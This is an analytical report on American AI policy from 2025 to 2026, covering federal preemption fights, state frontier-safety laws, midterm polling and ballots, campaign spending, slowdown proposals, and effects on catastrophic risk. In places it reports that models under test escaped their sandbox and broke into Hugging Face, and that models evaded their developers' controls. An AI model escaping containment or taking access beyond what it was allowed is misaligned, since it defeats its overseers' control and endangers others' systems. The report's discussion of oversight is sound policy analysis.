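The biggest dispute over AI in Congress was whether the states or the federal government should make the rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a broad preemption provision, meaning one that overrides state law. It would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made this moratorium a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists.

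Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the moratorium. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. Not all of the 99 opposed preemption, since Cruz himself voted for deletion after his compromise failed. Still, almost no senator was willing to vote openly for a clause that the largest AI companies wanted.

Republican leaders tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws, but Congress again did not pass the measure (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In it, he told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also made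 states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money left over after networks were built.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with a law Congress has passed. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

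Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any judge had decided the lawsuits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notifying people, on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried legislators, but Polis already favoured a federal moratorium and might have wanted the change anyway.

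ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

That month two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

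In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as requiring audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill as introduced would bar states from putting new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases.

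On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead. If Congress gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident, ordinary preemption would void a state's 15-day deadline, while a floor would keep that deadline and void only weaker ones, such as 60 days. But rules often differ in kind, so somebody would have to decide whether a state law that requires audits but less disclosure is "more protective" than a federal one.

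### What California and New York require

The two state laws most exposed to such a bill are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, days after Trump's order. Both deal with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Joe Biden had used, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, a summary of how they assessed those risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped with weapons or escaped its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency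 services office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's version. The final law still gives companies less time than California's to report an incident (72 hours) and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

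Neither state can block the release of an AI model, but together they restored much of what Biden had required in 2023 and Trump had ended, with public disclosure and penalties for violations.

### The midterms

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. They gained seven Senate seats to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press expected them to finish with about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centres, PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

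The figure that received the most attention came from the NBC News exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Other pollsters got very different answers that autumn. Lundry collected most of the results below, and the last is from Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

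| Question | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | TrueDot.ai, half the sample | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| How large a factor were AI and data centres? | NBC News | 56% crucial or major |
| Did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote at all? | TrueDot.ai, other half | 33% yes |
| How important were AI data centres? | AP Voter Poll | About 25% "crucial" |
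| Which issue was most important? | TrueDot.ai | 3% data centres |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal | 1% AI |

The best evidence is the comparison between the two halves of TrueDot's sample, because the company divided its 1,952 registered voters at random. Letting people say first that an issue had not influenced them lowered the result by 24 percentage points. OpenAI paid for the poll and might have welcomed a low figure, but random assignment makes the difference hard to dismiss.

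These questions measure salience, meaning how much an issue affects someone's vote. Salience can be low even when people have strong opinions about an issue. Buchanan's respondents ranked AI last among their reasons for voting, but they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, yet most Republicans voted for Republican candidates, as CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) noted.

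Even NBC's 56% was well below the figures for some other issues in the same poll, in which 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), a column in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that data centres mattered a great deal as an issue because nobody would have named them as their top concern in 2024. But it acknowledged that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, and suggested that Republicans may have turned against data centres too, leaving Democrats less to attack.

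Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats had records of promoting AI. That is weak evidence that they lost because of AI. Republicans in Congress favoured data centres much more than Democrats did, so any large swing against the party would have unseated many supporters of AI.

### The local votes on data centres

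Votes on local measures are easier to interpret because people were deciding something specific. Mills reported that opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. Lundry, a pollster, built a tracker for Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) and counted 47 measures in ten states. Opponents won 46 of them and 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes.

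The council in Wilmington, Ohio, had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a proposal to require an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved.

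Wording probably mattered in these votes too. Lundry calculated that restrictions averaged 76% support when the ballot said "data center" and 64% when it did not. Advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres at all averaged 81% against them, while measures that only set up a procedure averaged 51%. The places that voted also differed in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than TrueDot's experiment.

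These towns are not a representative sample of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and many places held votes because residents were already angry enough to organise. But the result fits the national exit polls, in which 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions.

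### What voters were objecting to

The votes are much weaker evidence of what people think about AI safety. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. University of Houston researchers found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill.

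Voters also worried about jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that young union members in Michigan were afraid of what AI would do to the careers they were starting. He thought voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world changing beyond their control. Some voters were also angry at politicians. 28% of TrueDot's respondents said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% mentioned the facilities themselves.

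Trump's unpopularity makes the congressional results even harder to interpret. Gage (2026) warned in *The AI factions* that the effect of AI groups' campaign spending is hard to separate from that of a wave in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, found no single Democratic mandate on AI.

A town's ban on data centres above 25 megawatts does not require AI developers to test their models, and companies can build elsewhere. Someone who voted for the ban may want strict rules on biological risks or may never have heard of those risks.

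### Why policy did not follow opinion

Voters gave AI low priority, which explains much of the gap. A president loses few votes by ending a reporting requirement that most people do not know exists, even if they would support it when asked. Campaign professionals also acted as if AI would sway few voters. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that two rival networks, one wanting stronger AI safeguards and the other lighter rules, spent more than $50 million, but their advertisements mostly avoided the subject.

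A second explanation is the influence of concentrated interests. A few companies gain a great deal from lighter rules, while the benefits of safety are spread over everyone, so the companies have more reason to lobby than the public does. Trump's December order gave the largest developers part of the preemption they had asked for. This explanation fits Congress less well, since Congress refused preemption twice in 2025 despite heavy lobbying. Industry seems to have done better with officials who could act without a public vote.

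There is less evidence on distrust of regulators. In the Pew survey in which 58% feared too little regulation, 62% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. People who hold both views may support rules without supporting any agency that would enforce them. That could weaken pressure for a new regulator, but nobody has shown that it changed a legislator's vote. In Britain, the public strongly supported a power to stop dangerous products, but that support did not produce a law.

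Vague poll questions make the gap between what the public wants and what legislators do look wider than it is. Someone who wants "rules for AI safety" might be content with voluntary tests, SB 53 or a ban on the largest models, and Gallup would count all three as the same answer. The Trump administration could claim to satisfy part of that demand with the voluntary White House Accord. Polls that describe a specific duty and its cost would guide legislators better.

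Policy came closest to opinion where officials had to answer a narrow question in public, as with the Senate's moratorium vote and the local ballots. The next Congress will face more such questions. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected no quick result. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but their roughly 54 senators and 255 representatives are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. An AI law will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

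## How safety advocates changed their strategy

Safety advocates began trying to win over Republicans in early 2025, after two defeats. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a safety bill covering the largest AI models, and in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Advocates then changed their arguments, did more of their work in the states and eventually spent heavily on elections.

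Safety advocates want different things. ControlAI, the nonprofit that published *Superintelligent AI*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, which it considers an extinction risk. Others would accept audits or public reports. Anthropic campaigns for rules on frontier models and also sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in what the rules require.

### Safety as national security

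Anthropic framed its submission on the AI Action Plan in terms of national security, and the Alliance for Secure AI used the word "secure" in its name. The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute under a new name and had it test models for security risks. The security language may have helped the institute survive, but OpenAI also wanted to keep a version of it.

Advocates disagree about whether this was a good trade-off. Defenders can point out that Republicans who saw "safety" as a cover for censorship still funded security testing. Britain's institute kept studying loss of control under its new name.

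Critics think the language conceded too much. The AI Now Institute argues that the earlier focus on existential risk had already brought governments closer to the companies they were supposed to oversee. It points to a public computing programme that officials first presented as a counterweight to the industry's concentrated power and then, in Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, as a project for national competitiveness. The institute also says that treating AI as a security matter is one cause of Europe's drift toward deregulation.

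Critics who blame the shift to security language for the loss of government work on AI bias are only partly right. Trump opposed that work before advocates changed their vocabulary, so different wording is unlikely to have saved it in the United States. The criticism is more plausible in Britain, where ministers dropped bias from the AI Safety Institute's remit when they renamed it the AI Security Institute.

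Their point about China is stronger, because if AI is a weapon, a government has a reason to build it first. When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Advocates who had spent a year describing AI as a matter of national power had made that answer harder to rebut.

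### Transparency rules in the states

At the state level, advocates pushed for transparency requirements instead of licences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called transparency legislation "the right place to start" in an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted in January.

The smaller request was easier to defend against the claim that rules slow innovation, which had helped defeat the California bill. Even Anthropic opposed that bill at first, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but that "we are not certain of this", according to the AI Now Institute.

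The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 are the advocates' clearest success. They created binding duties while Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and both governors signed before Claude Mythos gave politicians a new reason to worry. But Congress could still override both laws.

### Unions, churches and parents

In March 2026 more than 40 organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping people in charge of AI. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign on catastrophic risk, also endorsed it.

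The best sign that such an alliance could work was the Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws, when Marsha Blackburn was concerned about children and artists rather than catastrophic risk. But that vote came eight months before the declaration, and no federal law has followed. Members of such a wide coalition can oppose a bill for different reasons, but they have to agree on far more to write one. A teachers' union may care most about classrooms and jobs, while ControlAI wants to ban a technology that does not yet exist.

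### Who paid for the election campaigns

The industry side organised first. Its main group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Common Dreams later reported that it had raised $125 million.

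Public First, the main network on the safety side, has separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million by July 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and Gage puts the total at $40 million by November. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, are concerned more with who controls AI than with catastrophe. They campaigned against politicians they considered too close to the industry.

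| Group | Main funders | Aim | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light national rules that override state laws | Won mostly safe seats; lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
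| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for politicians | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

By 6 November 2026, groups favouring regulation had spent about $44.4 million and the industry side $27.9 million, according to figures Gage took from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. In an early snapshot of the tracker, with entries up to 10 April, the industry side led by $8.15 million to $3.56 million.

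These totals do not show which side had more money. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker uses official filings to count spending for or against federal candidates by a selected list of committees. It excludes state races and general advertising about AI. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the campaign ended, so the $27.9 million was only part of what it had raised. Stan reported that another tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million for both sides combined across 68 House and Senate seats.

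Not all of Anthropic's donations belong in the campaign total either. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the company had restricted its contribution to policy education. Public First Action has also drawn criticism for not disclosing some of its donors. In Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, one donor to an allied super PAC said he wanted to counteract the industry's spending in Washington. That motive is reasonable, but keeping donors secret is awkward for a movement whose main legislative demand is transparency.

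### What a candidate's victory shows

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's law. WYSU (2026) reported that an industry advertisement argued laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, roughly a third of the safety side's national total. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

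Many wins are even weaker evidence, because the candidates would probably have won anyway. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* found that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober in Texas, who won his primary outright in a race that was never close. The advertisement for him did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so his voters were not choosing an AI policy.

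In November, party mattered more than AI money. Public First backed both Democrats and Republicans, and its candidates' results split largely by party. In one Florida district, the industry side supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm supported his opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as Democrats did in many districts. The national swing toward Democrats also explains most of the losses among candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed, but not that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. His defeat alone is weak evidence that the groups' opposition made a difference.

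Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argued that campaigns win by "stitching together intense voters", even when those voters are few. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought this plausible in *Was this the AI election?*, although fewer than 0.5% of respondents in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. They noted that abortion and gun safety have never been among most voters' top concerns either.

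The money could also influence politicians who win without it. Innovation Council Action, a group backed by David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda before deciding whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A legislator might change a vote to avoid becoming a target, and that influence wouldn't show up in a count of election wins. The new Congress's votes on AI in 2027 will be the first good evidence of it.

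### Calls for a slowdown

By the summer of 2026, some advocates wanted more than information about dangerous models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Shortly afterwards, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it.

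The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together because, they wrote, each company and country was afraid to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, contrasted it with a 2023 call for a pause, which came from outside the leading companies and failed.

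In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI abilities. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his three proposals:

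1. Companies give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops, so that they can watch safety work from inside. Anthropic committed itself to this, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.
2. Companies and democratic governments agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. The United States seeks agreements with China. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be easiest, shared testing before release harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself hardest of all.

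He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. Improvements to software are harder to count than missiles, so the agreement would need a way to check what happens inside companies.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing these ideas into law and requiring risk assessments, tests and audits. This went well beyond the transparency legislation he had recommended in January. Although Amodei was a leading advocate of slowing down, he still rejected a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He therefore accepted part of the argument about rivals that governments had used to justify speeding up.

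Other advocates found this inadequate. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to pause immediately, even if no other company did, though he admitted the pause could not last long. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial competition but questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is a good reason for governments to set the limits, and Amodei's plan only partly provides for that.

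Campaigners for a complete ban on superintelligent AI have had less success. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in Britain and the United States. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

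### The charge of exaggeration

Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about AI that would not come true. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). In *The case against AI hysteria*, Harsanyi (2026) feared that alarm would lead to bad policy and hand technological leadership to China. Mark Zuckerberg objected to the employees' statement on the day it appeared, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it. He argued that preaching doom and centralising control was more dangerous.

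Some evidence supports the sceptics, including the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant help with core biology tasks. Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months is also a forecast, and far more extreme than anything that had happened. But the break-in at Hugging Face was real, and OpenAI had little to gain from admitting it. A company's commercial motives are a reason to check its warnings, especially when it wants investors' money, but they do not make the warnings false.

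Critics on the left, such as Lennard (2026) in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argue instead that the debate over apocalypse or redemption leaves out data centres and military AI. Lennard wants governments to restrain the industry for different reasons than safety advocates do, so her argument gives little support to Trump or Sacks.

### Advocacy and events in 2026

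Events did more than campaigns to bring about the American controls of June 2026. Klare attributes the change to models that evaded their developers' controls, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Claude Mythos. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had said in February that politics was moving in his direction "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". His statement deserves some weight because heads of advocacy groups usually have reason to claim credit.

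Advocates may have had more influence on the White House Accord, which companies signed 17 days after Amodei's first essay. Its independent audits resemble his proposal for outside evaluators. But the disclosures about AI agents had already given companies and officials a reason to act, and a voluntary agreement placed little burden on them. The White House also took steps that September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei had just called for this kind of cooperation, but governments usually take much longer than a few weeks to prepare such arrangements.

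In Britain, the campaign for a ban failed in September, but by the end of November Burnham was calling for human control of AI. His warning drew on what AI companies and the AI Security Institute had told him. The institute could brief him because it had survived the government's turn from safety to opportunity. This gives some support to advocates who thought keeping the institute was worth giving up the word "safety".

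## Whether the turn changed the level of catastrophic risk

The turn raised catastrophic risk if the risk in 2026 was higher than it would have been had governments kept their 2024 policies. Even a large rise in risk between 2024 and 2026 would not show that the turn caused any of it, because AI models became far more capable in those two years and would probably have done so under almost any policy.

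The answer also depends on what the turn is compared with. A modest counterfactual keeps only what existed in December 2024: Joe Biden's order, the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, the institutes' original remits and the EU's original timetable. A more generous one assumes that governments would also have kept their promises, with Britain passing its AI law and ministers agreeing on shared thresholds for severe risk. The turn looks more harmful against the generous counterfactual, but the modest one is the fairer test because governments often break such promises without any change of direction.

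Some events after the turn might have happened without it. The Center for American Progress criticised Donald Trump's 2026 controls but accepted that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic's Mythos model.

### From a policy to a catastrophe

A change of policy can affect the risk of catastrophe only through a chain of other changes:

1. A government changes a rule, or signals that it cares less about one.
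2. Companies test, protect or release their models differently.
3. Models become more capable, or their safeguards become weaker.
4. More people can misuse the models, or the models gain access to more important systems.
5. An attack or accident follows that nobody contains in time.

The evidence is fairly good on companies' behaviour and gets weaker with each later step towards catastrophic risk. The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about whether the turn changed that risk. To take a hypothetical example, if the turn had doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the chance of getting through two years without one would have fallen only from about 98% to 96%.

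### What companies promised

Of the six companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by December 2024 published the safety frameworks promised at Seoul. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025).

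That growth is poor evidence that the turn did no harm, because companies had made that promise before the turn. Newer laws then gave them another reason to document their practices. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices matched legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

While more companies published frameworks, the leading companies weakened their most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and announced "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. But Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" those requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

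Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under its previous policy, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause. The new version drops the implied promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that protection against foreign states stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

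Anthropic (2026) is the most direct evidence that the turn changed how a leading developer behaved. It gave three reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". It wrote that governments had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction in Washington.

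This is still Anthropic's own explanation of a decision that also helped it compete. The problems with tests and safeguards would have existed under Biden too. Anthropic had also begun to loosen its policy before Trump's election in November 2024. The policy's second version, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones.

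Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters it had switched on in May 2025, after the turn, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

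### Ratings and published tests

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies. The table gives overall scores for the six companies in the institute's 2024 index, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D. The later scores come from its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
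|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.63 |

These scores rose on average, mostly in the first half of 2025, which is evidence against the turn having caused a collapse in safety practice. But the panel judged companies on 42 indicators in 2024 and 37 in 2026, and some of its members changed. OpenAI declined to take part in 2024, which lowered its transparency grade, but answered the survey in 2026. Part of its improvement may therefore reflect better cooperation with the panel.

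The grades for testing rose and then slipped. In risk assessment, OpenAI went from a C in 2024 to a B in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), then to a C+ in July 2026. Anthropic went from a C+ to a B and back to a C+. In 2024, reviewers complained that xAI had published no substantial pre-release tests. In 2026, they found that it still had no procedure linking a worrying test result to a release decision.

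The 2026 reviewers also judged the companies' promises more harshly than the average indicates. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios interpreted this in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. OpenAI changed its pledge ten months before Anthropic did, so it cannot have been copying Anthropic's new policy.

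A second rating, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gave companies an average openness score of 41 out of 100. That is 17 points lower than the year before, but several criteria were stricter in 2025, so the two averages are not comparable. The fall in participation is more worrying, with only 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, though a more demanding questionnaire could also have put some off.

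Ratings can miss what a company does in an emergency. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the monitors flag a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot determine within 30 minutes whether it is a false alarm.

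No American rule required any of this. By November OpenAI had also brought in four outside groups to assess its safety work on site, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company became more careful in practice 16 months after it had loosened its written requirements. An accident seems to have influenced it more than government policy did in either direction. However, OpenAI said the changes were not only a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

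### Computing and the pace of progress

More computing power lets developers train more capable models, so a policy that speeds up data centre construction could lead to dangerous abilities sooner. Epoch AI's figures imply an eightfold increase in capacity at Abilene, the first Stargate site, in the 14 months to November 2026.

But builders had needed about 16 months to get the first building there running. If other new sites take as long, a data centre begun because of Trump's first orders could not have opened before about May 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the computing used to train it probably came mostly from sites begun before the turn. Any effect on computing is more likely to appear later, and it will be hard to separate from the effect of investors' hopes of profit. Biden had also offered federal land for data centres, so even without the turn,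 companies would have had some government help with building.

The British institute found that models' hacking abilities improved faster in 2026 than in 2025. Ending the reports Biden required from companies cannot explain much of the speedup, because those reports never limited how much computing power a company could use or how fast it could train models.

### Access to people and important systems

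The turn's effect on exposure is easier to see. Governments wanted more people and agencies, including the armed forces, to use AI. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Some of this predates Trump's return to office, and his June 2026 security memorandum required testing as well as faster adoption. Most official uses of AI, such as summarising documents, could not cause a catastrophe. The danger comes from giving a model control over weapons, networks or its own successors.

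Cheap misuse matters more. Mythos could find and exploit some software flaws for less than $50 a run, so an attacker with such a model would not need a government's budget. But Biden's order would not have stopped a less cautious company from selling such a model, so this danger would have existed even without the turn.

### What expert opinion can add

Experts on AI disagree widely about catastrophic risk, and a change in their forecasts would not isolate the effect of policy. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% in January 2025 and 10% in late 2026 might have been reacting to Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face or a change in the wording of the question. A survey's average could also change because different people answered. To isolate the turn's effect, researchers would have to ask the same experts for two estimates on the same day, one for the world as it is and one for a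 world with 2024 policies.

Even those answers would be guesses about a world nobody has observed. Experts have also been wrong about things that are much easier to check, such as the novice biology trial.

The safety index allows a limited comparison between 2024 and 2026, because Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur sat on both panels. The best grade for companies' plans to keep very advanced AI under control was a D+ both times, though the grades assess those plans and do not forecast catastrophe. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the race to build more capable models had become "more extreme" and blamed companies for backing away from their commitments. His comments fit the view that risk had grown, but they do not show how much governments contributed.

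### The case that little changed

The Center for American Progress pointed out that Biden's order contained only two main kinds of rules for AI and cloud companies. Neither let officials stop a dangerous release. The reporting requirement covered very few models when Trump ended it. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to show their models to government testers voluntarily, and California and the EU required much of what the federal government had stopped requiring. The reporting requirement could have prevented only a catastrophe caused by a model that its developer had tested but would not otherwise have discussed with officials.

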